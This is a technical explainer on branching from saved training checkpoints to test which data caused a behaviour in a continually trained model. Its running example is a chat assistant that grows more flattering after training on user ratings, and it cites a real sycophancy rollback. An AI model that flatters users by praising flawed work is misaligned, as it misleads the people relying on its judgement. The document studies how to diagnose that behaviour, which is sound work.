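# Branching from saved checkpoints to test which training data changed a continually trained model

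## What a checkpoint branch is and when it is needed

A checkpoint branch is a training run that starts from a saved copy of a machine-learning model and leaves out some of the data the original model later learned from. Developers and auditors can use one to test whether that data gave the model a particular behaviour. They train the branch, measure the behaviour, and compare the result with the same measurement for the model that learned from the data.

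Such claims often come from training data attribution, which estimates how much particular training data changed a model's behaviour. An attribution method gives each piece of data an attribution score without removing the data and retraining. A branch is actually trained without the data, so it can show that a score is wrong. It can do this only for the question that branch tests, such as how this one run would have looked two days later without this one day's data. A score that estimates something else, such as an average effect over many possible runs, can disagree with the branch and still be a good estimate of that effect.

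### Example – a rise in flattery

In this invented example, a company updates its chat assistant every night on that day's conversations and user ratings. Each day's data is a segment, meaning a stretch of training data whose effect someone may want to test. After 60 days, the assistant has trained on 60 segments. After each update, staff show it the same 500 flawed drafts and count the replies that praise the draft without mentioning the flaw. The share of such replies is 12% after segment 40 and 19% after segment 60. An attribution method gives segment 41 the highest score for the rise, and the company has to decide whether to believe that result.

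OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. OpenAI did not describe any training run that separated their effects.

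### What a training run carries from one step to the next

A training run adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, in a long series of small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. It then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and changes the weights in the opposite direction.

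The optimizer is the rule for changing the weights. In the formulas below, θ stands for the weights, g for the batch's gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The arrow means "becomes".

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest rule:

θ ← θ − η g

Plain SGD carries nothing forward except the weights. Given the same weights, batch and learning rate, it makes the same move whatever happened earlier.

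SGD with momentum also keeps a velocity, v, which is a fading sum of past gradients:

v ← μ v + g, then θ ← θ − η v

The factor μ sets how fast old gradients fade. When μ is 0.9, a common value, a gradient from ten steps ago still contributes about 35% as much as it did at first. The next step depends partly on the velocity, so *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of a run as the weights and the velocity together.

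Most current language models train with AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight. One, m, averages recent gradients. The other, s, averages their squares:

θ ← (1 − η λ) θ − η m / (√s + ε)

Here λ shrinks the weights slightly at each step, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and both averages are corrected for starting at zero. Dividing by √s gives each weight its own step size, which depends on that weight's past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that removing an example from a batch therefore changes both averages as well as the weights, and that the changed averages affect later steps.

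The full training state is everything that the next update depends on: the weights, the optimizer's memory, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the random-number generator's state and the place in the data. Some systems also have a gradient scaler, which stops very small gradients from vanishing in low-precision arithmetic. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a report on building speech recognition, includes the scaler in the training state. According to the report, a restart can reconstruct any of these items differently, so two consecutive jobs of 20,000 steps are generally not equivalent to one of 40,000.

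A checkpoint is a saved copy of some or all of this state at one step. A checkpoint with only the weights is enough to run the assistant, but with AdamW it is not enough to continue the training as it would have gone.

### What an attribution claim asserts

Saying that segment 41 caused the rise in flattery means that the assistant would have flattered less if it had never trained on that segment. The claim compares the existing model with a hypothetical one. *GUDA* (2026), which studies image generators, defines attribution to a group of data the same way, as the difference between a model trained on everything and a model trained without the group.

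The usual reference test is to build the missing model. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, describe the idealised version, leave-one-out retraining: remove one item, train again, and measure the change on a chosen query. For the flattery case, the effect can be written as

effect of the segment = flattery with the segment − flattery without it

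A positive number means the segment raised flattery. Papers differ on the order of subtraction, so it helps to check the sign before comparing a published score with a measured effect.

Attribution methods try to predict this difference with less compute. Some score how similar a training example is to the query. Others compare gradients and count a training example as helpful if a step on it would also lower the loss on the query. Influence functions estimate how the trained weights would shift if an example counted slightly more or less in the training loss. Trajectory-based methods either track a small change through the recorded updates or add up gradient comparisons at several checkpoints.

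A method can use saved checkpoints without branching from them. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores each training example by using saved checkpoints to estimate how far the example's update moved the weights towards their final values. This involves no retraining, and the score remains an estimate however many checkpoints are used.

Most methods score a segment by adding up the scores of its individual examples, which also assumes that the examples don't interact. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that ranking data by individual scores ignores these interactions. A thousand near-identical conversations in segment 41 might matter a great deal as a group, even though removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

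For these reasons, researchers check scores by removing data and training again. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes a test with planted falsehoods, such as sentences in which Canada replaces Italy. The test deletes the ten training examples that a method ranks highest for each entity, retrains the model, and counts how often it still gives the false answer. Comparing different methods' scores with each other is a weaker check. If two methods estimate the same quantity and disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. They recommend checking each method against a reference that measures the same behaviour after the same change to the data and the same kind of training.

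### Why retraining from the start is often impossible

The first obstacle to retraining is the amount of compute it takes. In *LoRIF* (2026), checking 50 single-example removals took 2,550 training runs, because each of 50 random seeds required one model trained on all the data and 50 models trained with one example removed. Those runs used GPT2-small, which is tiny by current standards, and a training set of 1,024 sequences. When an assistant has trained for months on top of an expensive base model, its developers will rarely repeat the full training even once to check a disputed score.

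The early data or the early states may also be gone. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a language model whose training stopped at step 154,000 of a planned 240,000. The training machine and the cloud account that held it no longer exist. Smaller losses are probably more common. The Kenyan-language project chose how many checkpoints to keep for each run, and some early runs kept fewer. During the training of a 120-billion-parameter model described in *Reversible Foundations* (2026), an error while saving left the newest checkpoint unreadable, and the developers had to continue from one 100 steps older.

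The third obstacle, which would remain even with unlimited money and perfect archives, is that a continually trained model helps produce its own later training data. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model from user interactions. According to the post, which Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, each cycle collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint and can produce a new one in about five hours. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which each updated model is redeployed to users to collect data for the next round.

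In the flattery case, suppose that segment 41 made the assistant more flattering. Users on day 42 then talked to that assistant, and their ratings went into segment 42. An assistant without segment 41 would have had different conversations, which no archive contains. The tester therefore has to choose between training on the recorded later data (fixed-log replay) and letting the altered model gather its own (recollection), and the two methods measure different effects.

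Branching deals with the first two obstacles but not the third. It needs one usable checkpoint from before the segment and the data and settings used after that checkpoint, but nothing earlier. How often such checkpoints exist will vary a good deal. The model in *Sona Technical Report* (2026) trains continuously on user actions and produces a new checkpoint every ten minutes, or 8,640 in 60 days if training never stops. Storing the full training state each time would be expensive. A team that stores it once a week can only branch from the last saved state before the segment and must repeat the training in between.

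If a model is small and its training data are complete, full retraining is still the better way to test a claim about all of training. A branch also cannot test the effect of disputed data that the model saw before the oldest surviving checkpoint.

### The basic procedure

In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues ran the closest published version of this test. They took saved checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open language model, and restored the optimizer state and learning-rate schedule. They then changed selected documents in the next stretch of data, kept everything else in its original order, and continued training. For comparison, they also reran training on the original data. The steps for the flattery case are as follows.

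1. **Choose a checkpoint before the segment.** The checkpoint at the end of segment 40 is best, because it leaves the least training to repeat.
2. **Restore it.** Load the whole training state, including AdamW's two averages and the place in the data.
3. **Run a control replay.** Train from the checkpoint with nothing withheld, and compare the result with the logged continuation, which is the training that actually followed. The two should agree closely, although identical runs on parallel hardware can still differ a little.
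4. **Run the branch.** Restore the same checkpoint again, withhold segment 41, and train on the later segments with the same settings.
5. **Measure both runs at chosen horizons.** A horizon is the number of training steps between the withheld segment and the measurement. The company might choose the ends of segments 42, 43 and 60, and should do so before it sees any results.
6. **Compare.** At each horizon, subtract the flattery rate in the branch from the rate in the control replay.

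Suppose the control replay reaches 19% at the end of segment 60 and the branch reaches 13%. The measured effect of segment 41 at that point is then 6 percentage points, out of a total rise of 7. If both runs end at 19%, the claim that segment 41 explains the assistant's present flattery fails this test, even if the runs differed for a few days before then. One pair of runs is weak evidence in either case, because chance may have affected the gap.

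Comparing the branch with the control replay is safer than comparing it with the original log, because the replay went through the same restoration as the branch. If the restored schedule is slightly wrong, the error affects both runs. A comparison with the original log would mix that error with the effect of the segment.

Running both the control replay and the branch to the end of segment 60 takes 39 days' worth of training data, 20 for the replay and 19 for the branch. Stopping both at the end of segment 43 takes only five days' worth in total, but the shorter test doesn't show what happened to the effect over the next 17 days.

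A positive result would not show that segment 41 was the only cause. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the model became worse at those facts. But its accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above that of a baseline that always gives the most common answer, so something besides those documents contributed. One branch also would not confirm that segment 41 deserved the highest score of the sixty, because segment 17 might have a larger effect that nobody has measured.

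Published retraining checks also differ in what they restore. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) removed random subsets of data from short stretches of training and retrained from the same checkpoint each time. Zhang and colleagues skipped an entire stage of training and started the next from the checkpoint saved before the skipped stage, but they reset the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. A reset may suit a pipeline that resets both at every stage anyway. In the flattery case, it would add a second change to the branch, so the company could attribute the difference in flattery to segment 41 only if the control replay had the same reset.

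## Choosing the counterfactual question

Before the company in the flattery example restores a checkpoint, it has to decide what "without segment 41" means. It could ask what would happen if the assistant skipped the updates on that day's conversations and then trained on the same later conversations as before. It could ask what would happen if the assistant skipped them and then talked to users itself, which would change its later training data too. Or it could ask what usually happens when an assistant of this kind misses such a day. These questions can have different correct answers. The company should write down its question before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick the answer that suits it.

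### The effect as a difference between two outcomes

Statisticians define the effect of a cause by comparing potential outcomes, the values that a quantity would take with and without the cause. The effect of segment 41 is then Y(with segment 41) − Y(without segment 41), where Y is the flattery rate at a stated time. Zhang and colleagues use this notation for whole stages of training and point out that the final model shows only one of the two outcomes, because the stage either took place or did not. Doctors have the same problem with a patient who has taken a drug, so they compare groups of patients. A tester who has a checkpoint from before the segment can resume from it without the segment to produce the missing outcome, as long as the rest of the run is repeatable.

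The narrowest effect of this kind is the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. It is the change in one particular run's outcome when one item is missing from one update and everything else stays the same. Deng and colleagues, who credit the idea to Hara and colleagues (2019), write it as

effect = ℓ(θ′, v) − ℓ(θ, v)

Here ℓ(θ, v) is the final model's loss on a test example v, and θ′ denotes the final weights the run would have reached if the item had been missing from that update. A positive number means removing the item raised the loss, so the item had helped. The order of subtraction is reversed from the flattery formula.

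This effect is defined for a single use of an item. Suppose a conversation enters training on night 41 and again on night 50, because the company mixes in some old data. Leaving it out of the update on night 41 does not remove its second use. The two uses may also have different effects, because the model's weights have changed between them. To apply the definition to a segment, the tester leaves out every use of the data in that segment.

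### One run or the average of many

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the initial weights and the order of the data are often random. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that earlier attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. They instead propose single-model attribution, which aims to predict how one specific model would have behaved if its data had been different. Their definition fixes the initial weights, the data order and every other source of randomness, so that only the data can change the outcome.

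They also show why a prediction of the average can miss a particular model:

average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

A better attribution method can reduce the first term but not the variance, which comes from chance in training. If the final flattery rates of runs without segment 41 average 13% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a method that predicts exactly 13% will still be off by about 2 points for a typical run.

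The single-run effect is the right target when someone wants to assign blame for a deployed model's behavior. A regulator who asks why an assistant flattered its users wants to know about the particular assistant they used. If segment 41 raised that assistant's flattery by 6 points, it did so even if the same data would usually have had a smaller effect. But the effect may depend on an accident, such as the order in which the training program shuffled the conversations, and may then be a poor reason to distrust similar data.

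The average effect is more useful for planning the next model. Suppose the company repeats the comparison with five random seeds and finds effects of 6, 1, −1, 2 and 0 points, where the 6 belongs to the deployed run. The average of 1.6 points helps the company decide whether filtering such conversations out of future training is worthwhile, but it badly understates the effect in the deployed model.

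Ilyas and Engstrom note that accurate single-run estimates, averaged over many seeds, also give the average effect. But nobody could recover the single-run effect of 6 from the average of 1.6. Branches from one checkpoint cover only part of the variation between runs, because they all share the same first 40 segments. A company that plans to train a new assistant from scratch would also need to know whether changing those segments would change the effect. Where hardware adds randomness, measuring even the single-run effect takes replicate runs.

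### Three choices that define the question

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) studies systems whose later training data depend on what they have already learned. According to the paper, researchers in this area often use similar words for different questions, and they usually disagree about the question rather than the quality of the estimates. An attribution question must specify what the tester removes, what happens to later data, and what the tester measures. The table applies these choices to the flattery test.

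| Choice | Some options | One possible flattery test |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester removes | One use of an item, every use of it, or a whole segment | All updates on segment 41 |
| What happens to later data | The recorded data stay, new data replace them for a limited time, or new data replace them throughout | The recorded segments 42 to 60 stay |
| What the tester measures | The final model, an earlier checkpoint, or the reward during training | Flattery on the 500 drafts at the ends of segments 42, 43 and 60 |

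In Rege's definition, "removing" an event means that the model does not learn from it, although the event still happened. In the flattery case, users still had their conversations on day 41 and may remember them on day 42. Comparing against a world in which those conversations never took place would be different, and no training run can produce that world.

Every version of the assistant responds to the same 500 drafts, so a difference in the flattery rate comes from the model. In live conversations, the rate would also depend on users' behaviour. If people bring more polished drafts to a blunter assistant, its live rate can change even though its weights have not.

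### Fixed-log replay and recollection

If a model learns from a fixed source, such as an archive of books, it does not matter whether the branch keeps the recorded later data (fixed-log replay) or gathers its own (recollection). Rege proves that the recollection effect equals the average replay effect when later data do not depend on the model. An assistant that learns from its users does not meet this condition.

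Suppose that segment 41 did make the assistant more flattering. On day 42, a user pasted in a weak business plan, received praise, and responded with thanks and a thumbs-up. A blunter assistant would have pointed out the flaw, and the user might then have argued, revised the plan or left. A branch that skips segment 41 but trains on the old log still learns from the user's approval of praise that the branch would probably not have given. It may therefore pick up some of the same flattery from segments 42 to 60.

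In the example from the basic procedure, the control replay reached 19% and the branch 13%, an effect of 6 points. Both runs used the old log. If the branch had trained on its own conversations, it might have ended at 12%, an effect of 7 points. It might also have ended at 16%, an effect of 3 points, if users had missed the praise and strongly rewarded the few flattering replies that remained. We cannot tell from the old log which would have happened.

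Fixed-log replay addresses the narrower question of how much learning from segment 41 added to the flattery, given the conversations that took place. It needs no users, and another tester with the same files can repeat it. It is also the right check for a trajectory-based attribution score that follows a change through the recorded updates, because such a score assumes that the later batches stay the same.

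Recollection estimates how flattering the assistant would be today if it had not learned from segment 41, which is probably what most people have in mind when they blame that day's data. The answer is an average over the many ways users could have reacted, and a single recollected branch shows only one of them.

Rege's version of recollection keeps everything up to and including the disputed event as it was and varies only the later data. Also fixing the later data would turn recollection into replay. If the tester fixed less, the result would average over other versions of day 41, and the question would no longer be about the data the company used.

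### Example – a two-round bandit

A bandit is a simple learning problem named after the slot machine. In each round, the learner chooses one of two arms, sees whether it pays, and adjusts p, its probability of choosing arm 1. Rege uses an update rule that works on the log-odds of arm 1, ln(p / (1 − p)):

- if arm 1 pays, the log-odds rise by η / p
- if arm 0 pays, the log-odds fall by η / (1 − p)
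- if the chosen arm does not pay, nothing changes.

The division means that a payout from an unlikely choice changes the learner more than a payout from a likely one.

The learner starts with p at 25%. In round 1 it chooses arm 1, which pays. The learning rate is about 0.275, which raises p to exactly 50%. In round 2 the learning rate is 1.5 and both arms always pay. The question is how learning from round 1 affected the final value of p.

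| | Learned from round 1 | Did not learn from round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing arm 1 in round 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Final p if round 2 is arm 1 | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Final p if round 2 is arm 0 | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Average final p with the learner's own choices | 50.0% | 28.1% |

Under fixed-log replay, both learners receive the same second round. If the log contains arm 1, the effect of learning from round 1 is 95.3 − 99.3, or −4.0 points. If it contains arm 0, the effect is +0.4 points. The original learner chose each arm half the time, so the average effect is −1.8 points. Learning from round 1 seems to have made arm 1 slightly less likely. The average is negative because the learner that skipped round 1 still has p at 25%, so a payout from arm 1 in round 2 moves p further.

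Under recollection, each learner makes its own choice in round 2. The learner that skipped round 1 chooses arm 1 only a quarter of the time, and its average final p is 28.1%. The effect of learning from round 1 is now +21.9 points, much larger and with the opposite sign.

Rege proves that the signs can differ in this way for a small change in the weight that the learner gives to round 1. The proof covers cases where arm 1 always gives a reward, arm 0 almost always does, and the second learning rate is above 1. The table uses the proof's starting values, but removes round 1 completely and assumes that both arms always give a reward, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The paper also explains the result in words, saying that a zero reward pushes the learner towards the better arm. Under the paper's own update rule a zero reward changes nothing, so the calculation is more reliable than this explanation.

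### Why replay alone cannot give the recollection effect

The two effects in the bandit differ by a quantity with a clear meaning:

recollection effect = average replay effect + effect of the shift in later data

In the example, 21.9 = −1.8 + 23.7. The last term comes from changing only how often the learner that skipped round 1 meets each second round. If that learner met arm 1 half the time, as the original learner did, its final p would average 51.8%. With its own choices, the average is 28.1%, which is 23.7 points lower.

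Rege derives the general version for a small change in the weight on an event. The shift term disappears if the changed learner would collect the same data, or if all the possible later data would lead to the same final result. It is large when the changed learner tends to collect data that lead to a different final result.

Rege proves that running more replays cannot determine the shift, even for a tester who knows how likely the original run was to produce each possible log and can replay the changed learner on all of them. The proof uses a learner whose second round returns 0 or 1, and that number is its final result. For the original learner, 0 and 1 are equally likely. Replaying any log returns the number in the log, whether or not the learner skipped round 1, so every replay shows an effect of zero.

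But in the proof, the chance of a 1 can depend to any degree on whether the learner skipped round 1. At one setting, the learner that skipped round 1 gets a 1 about 12% of the time, and at the opposite setting about 88%. The true effects of learning from round 1 are then about +38 and −38 points, although the logs and all the replays are the same in both cases.

Similarly, two groups of the assistant's users might have the same conversations with the flattering version but react in opposite ways to a blunter one. A company that has only the log of the flattering version cannot tell which group its users belong to, however many times it replays the log.

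### When logged data are enough

A tester can estimate the recollection effect from logged data if the model influences later data only through its actions, which for an assistant are its replies. The tester must also know the probability of each recorded action under both the original and the changed model. The original model must have had some chance of producing any later history that the changed model could produce, a condition called overlap. Finally, the tester must know the update rule and be able to calculate the outcome of interest from the available data.

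Under these conditions, Rege shows that the tester can replay the changed learner on each log and then reweight the results. The weight of a log is the probability of its actions under the changed learner divided by their probability under the original learner.

In the bandit, the learner that skipped round 1 chooses arm 1 with probability 25% instead of 50%, so logs with arm 1 get a weight of 0.5 and logs with arm 0 get a weight of 1.5. The weighted average of 99.3% and 4.3% is then 28.1%, the same as under recollection, but no new round is needed.

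The method allows users' messages to depend on earlier replies, as long as those replies are in the log. It fails if the model affects what users write, or how they rate it, in some other way that the tester does not understand. For example, the company might use an unrecorded rule to send harder requests to versions that score well on an internal test. Users might also form their opinion of the assistant in conversations they have excluded from logging. Rege proves that logged data do not determine the effect when such unknown influences are possible.

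Even if a chat assistant meets all the conditions, the result assumes that the tester knows every possible later history and its probability, but the company has recorded only one history. The weights also multiply from one reply to the next. If the changed assistant were 1% more likely than the original to give each of 1,000 recorded replies, the weight of that log would be 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. One log with such a weight gives almost no information about the average. Reweighting is therefore better suited to bandits and short interactions, where a tester can gather many comparable histories.

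### Letting later data change for a limited time

A tester who lacks the resources for full recollection may be able to run it for a short window. In Rege's version, the changed learner influences what data arrive for the next L rounds. After that, it trains until the end on data that arrive as they would for a learner that had not missed the event. This gives the average replay effect when L is zero and the full recollection effect when L covers all the remaining rounds.

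In the flattery case with L = 5, the branched assistant would talk to users on days 42 to 46. From day 47, they would talk to an assistant that had learned from segment 41 as well as from those five days. This differs slightly from switching back to the old log on day 47, because the conversations of days 42 to 46 would already have changed what came next.

The paper gives an upper limit for the error that the shorter window introduces:

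error ≤ B × the sum of (S × D × R) over all rounds after the window

- B is the largest change that the event can make to the learner at first.
- S is how strongly the data in a round respond to a change in the learner.
- D is how much the expected final result can vary with the data in that round.
- R is how much the updates since the event can have stretched or shrunk the first change.

Suppose 19 rounds follow the event, and S and D are the same in each. If every update shrinks the difference between the learners by 20%, a five-round window cuts the limit by about 68% compared with replay. If the difference does not shrink, the cut is only 26%. These percentages apply to the guaranteed limit, and the actual error may be much smaller. The guarantee also covers only small changes in the weight on an event, while a branch removes the segment completely. Rege does not estimate the four quantities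 for a language model, so a tester can use the formula mainly to see which circumstances make a short window risky.

Small learning rates can also make the two effects nearly equal. For the two-armed bandit, if p stays away from 0% and 100% and the learning rate is low enough, the gap between the average replay effect and the recollection effect is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate. With a constant learning rate, this bound also grows with the square of the number of later rounds, so doubling the rounds cancels the benefit of halving the learning rate. A low learning rate is therefore weaker evidence that the effects are close over 19 days than over two.

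### Local attribution in online reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and adjusts to the rewards it receives. In online reinforcement learning, the model collects a batch of experience, trains on it, and collects the next batch with its new weights. Every record can therefore affect both the weights and the later data, as in the flattery case.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by limiting attribution to one round. The model collects each round's data before training on it, so removing a record cannot change the others in that round. The paper scores each record by how its gradient lines up with the gradient of a chosen target, such as the model's expected reward.

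They then test the scores with what is in effect a very short checkpoint branch. They remove the records with negative scores, retrain from the weights at the start of the round, and compare the resulting model's reward with that of a model trained on all the records. The filtered data generally gave better results across the environments they tested. Replay and recollection are the same test here because the model collects no new training data between the removal and the measurement. In the flattery case, the equivalent is to measure the assistant as soon as the update on night 41 should have finished.

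Hu and colleagues do not claim to explain how a record affects the model many rounds later. They warn that scores that ignore changes in later data could contain errors that grow exponentially from round to round. They also write that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation". They attribute this partly to the scoring method, but mainly to the difficulty of tracing an effect through data that the model itself collects.

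*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this caution is needed. It followed the effects of individual records in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Some records that stabilised the lander looked harmful over a short period but helped in the long run. Scores from a single round also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

Liu and colleagues also ran recollection on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, over two consecutive rounds of training. They removed subsets of the data, retrained, and let the changed model collect new data for later rounds. They then checked two scores against the results. One score covered a removal's effect only through the later updates, while the other also included an estimate of how the removal changed the new data.

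The evaluation used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of removing subsets of data. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For Ant, the LDS was 0.191 without the estimated change in data and 0.192 with it. For HalfCheetah, it was 0.218 in both cases.

This is only weak evidence that changes in later data mattered little in these two tasks. An LDS of about 0.2 means both scores predicted the retraining results poorly, and the changed data could account for much of what they missed. Two rounds also leave little time for the data to diverge. Retraining once on fixed later data and once on fresh data would be a more direct comparison.

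The paper's mathematical argument for a small data effect assumes that the learning rate falls steadily after the point in training where the record was removed. A nightly update with a constant learning rate would not meet this assumption. Liu and colleagues say that the pattern "need not hold universally", and they leave open when changes in the data become the larger effect.

### When a tester can run recollection

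Recollection needs a data source that the tester can reset to its state at the checkpoint. Simulated robots and bandits with known payouts meet this requirement, as does some language-model training. For example, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older open language model, to produce less toxic text, using a separate classifier to reward its answers to prompts. A tester with the same prompts and classifier can restart such a run from a saved round and let the branch write its own answers.

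Since the company can't return real users to day 42, it could instead give the branch and the control to two randomly chosen groups of users today, and let each version learn only from its own group. This would be a useful experiment on current users, but they have already spent weeks with a more flattering assistant and may react differently than users did on day 42. It would also give some people an assistant that the company suspects is worse.

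The company could also simulate users with a second language model that writes their messages and rates the replies. It can check that the simulated users behave like the real users in the day 42 log when they talk to the original assistant. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because two simulations can both match the log and still react differently to a blunter assistant. Replays alone cannot give the recollection effect for the same reason. The company would also need evidence of how real users treated less flattering versions, such as conversations from before segment 41 or from an earlier trial with two versions.

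If the company has no such evidence, it should run fixed-log replay and make clear that the result depends on the recorded conversations. It could report that, given the conversations recorded after day 41, learning from segment 41 raised flattery by 6 percentage points by the end of segment 60. It should not report that the assistant would have been 6 points less flattering if it had never learned from that day, because the later conversations would also have been different without segment 41.

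## Restoring the checkpoint and reproducing the logged run

If the company tests the flattery claim with fixed-log replay, it starts from the checkpoint at the end of segment 40. Before it withholds any data, it should check that training from this checkpoint on the recorded data reproduces the assistant it deployed.

### What to save

A missing item often causes no error message, and training continues as a slightly different run.

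| Saved item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights at full precision | The run starts from a slightly different model |
| Optimizer memory | AdamW starts again with empty averages, so its first steps have the wrong size and direction |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | Steps are too large or too small, and the run may repeat its warm-up |
| Gradient scaler | The program may skip updates that the original run made, or make updates that it skipped |
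| Random-number states | Shuffling, sampling and other random choices turn out differently |
| Data order and place in the data | The model repeats some examples or misses others |
| Code, settings and hardware configuration | The same batch can produce a different update |

The deployed copy of the assistant is usually a poor substitute for the saved weights. Many training programs update a 32-bit copy of each weight, while companies often deploy a 16-bit copy. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart. Rounding a weight in that range can move it by up to 0.002, the same distance as 20 updates of 0.0001 in one direction.

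The gradient scaler can affect which data the model learns from. It multiplies the loss by a large number before the program computes gradients. If the gradients become too large for the number format, the program skips the update and lowers the multiplier. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) recorded ten skipped updates while training a plant disease classifier. A replay with a different multiplier could skip different batches and so accidentally withhold their data from the model.

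Restoring random-number states matters most when training adds noise on purpose. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) adds random noise to each update so that the trained model reveals little about any one training problem. On two sets of mathematics problems, the noise was eight to nine times as large as the largest signal the training data could contribute to an update. If a restart drew different noise, its updates would have little in common with the original ones.

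For a chat assistant, the company needs the conversations, the ratings as they stood that night, its filters, and any other model that scored the replies. Some update rules also use the probability that the assistant gave each reply when writing it. The company should log these probabilities, because the program that serves a model and the program that trains it can calculate noticeably different values for the same reply, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports.

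### Documented restarts

Ahmed and Abbas trained on a service that limits session length, so they designed their program to stop and resume. Besides the full training state, their checkpoints contain a fingerprint of the configuration and a running average of the weights. A tester needs that average if the company deploys averaged weights.

The program saves a checkpoint only after a complete update. Each update adds up the gradients of two small batches, so a checkpoint saved between the batches would also have to include the partial sum. The program writes each checkpoint to a temporary file and renames the file when it is complete, so a crash cannot leave a partial checkpoint that looks valid.

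Even so, the notebook for this run did not explicitly record AdamW's ε or the decay rates of its moving averages. Anyone repeating the training would have to find these values elsewhere or guess them.

Lee and colleagues resumed their main run at step 88,788 of 91,553 after it reached a time limit. They restored the weights, optimizer state, batch position and random-number state, and describe the restart as deterministic. Preparation, including rebuilding the dataset, took 2.35 hours, while the remaining training took 0.7 hours. A tester who plans many short branches should allow time for this preparation or save the processed data.

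The Kenyan-language speech project, by contrast, warned that its restarted jobs were generally not equivalent to one uninterrupted job. Lee and colleagues' description is also weaker evidence than a measured match, which requires an uninterrupted run for comparison. The company in the flattery case has such a run, because its log records what happened after segment 40.

### Why identical runs can differ

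Even a complete checkpoint does not guarantee an exact repeat. Computers round the results of floating-point additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even whole numbers, and it rounds 257 to 256. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the grouping:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Training programs usually add in a more precise format, which makes the errors much smaller, but they perform an enormous number of additions at every step. Several things can change the order:

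- **Parallel kernels.** A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). In some kernels, many threads add their results to a shared total as they finish, and they may finish in a different order each time. *DASH* (2026) compares this approach with a fixed order for attention, the part of a language model that relates the words in a text to each other.
- **The number of devices.** Tensor parallelism splits one calculation across several GPUs. Two GPUs add half of the terms each and four add a quarter each, so the grouping changes.
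- **Communication.** Machines that train a model together have to add up their gradients over a network, and the order of that addition also affects the rounding.
- **Batch size.** Some kernels divide their work differently when the batch is larger or smaller. A branch that removes part of a batch can therefore change the rounding for the examples that remain.

Changing the number of devices can cause the same difference from the log in every replay. For example, if the company trained on eight GPUs and replays on four, the replays may match each other exactly but not the log. If threads finish in a varying order, the replays also differ from each other.

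The differences are not always negligible. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a study of language models with one-bit weights, seeded all its experiments and documented the order in which each run used its random numbers. Reruns of one configuration still differed in loss by up to about 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) when training was stable. In some less stable setups, the rounding could determine whether a run stalled at the start.

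### What exact reproducibility costs

Developers can remove these differences by fixing the order of every addition, but this often slows the calculation. According to *DASH*, the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, lowers throughput by up to 37.9%. With that reduction, the same work takes about 1.6 times as long. *DASH* schedules the work differently and speeds up the deterministic calculation of attention gradients by up to 1.28 times.

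*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed so that outsiders can audit all of it. The run adds numbers in a fixed order, both within and between machines. On one machine, its kernels reached 3.3% of the hardware's theoretical peak, roughly a tenth of what optimized kernels reach. As the run grew towards six machines, its slowdown relative to PyTorch, the common training library, narrowed to about 5 times, partly because PyTorch lost more time to the slow network. Computing a hash, a short code that reveals any change in the training state, added about 6 seconds per step.

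If a branch writes its own replies during reinforcement learning, text generation must also be reproducible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes kernels that gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of an 8-billion-parameter model but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. A later version lowered that reduction to about 34%, and its developers extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement-learning training.

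Whether a tester should run the comparison deterministically depends on how much extra compute that takes. One control replay and one branch to the end of segment 43 together use five nights' worth of data. If deterministic runs take 5 times the normal compute, the pair uses as much as 25 normal nights. The company could instead run five ordinary pairs, which would also show how much the result varies. At 1.6 times the normal compute, a deterministic pair uses only as much as eight normal nights and is probably the better place to start.

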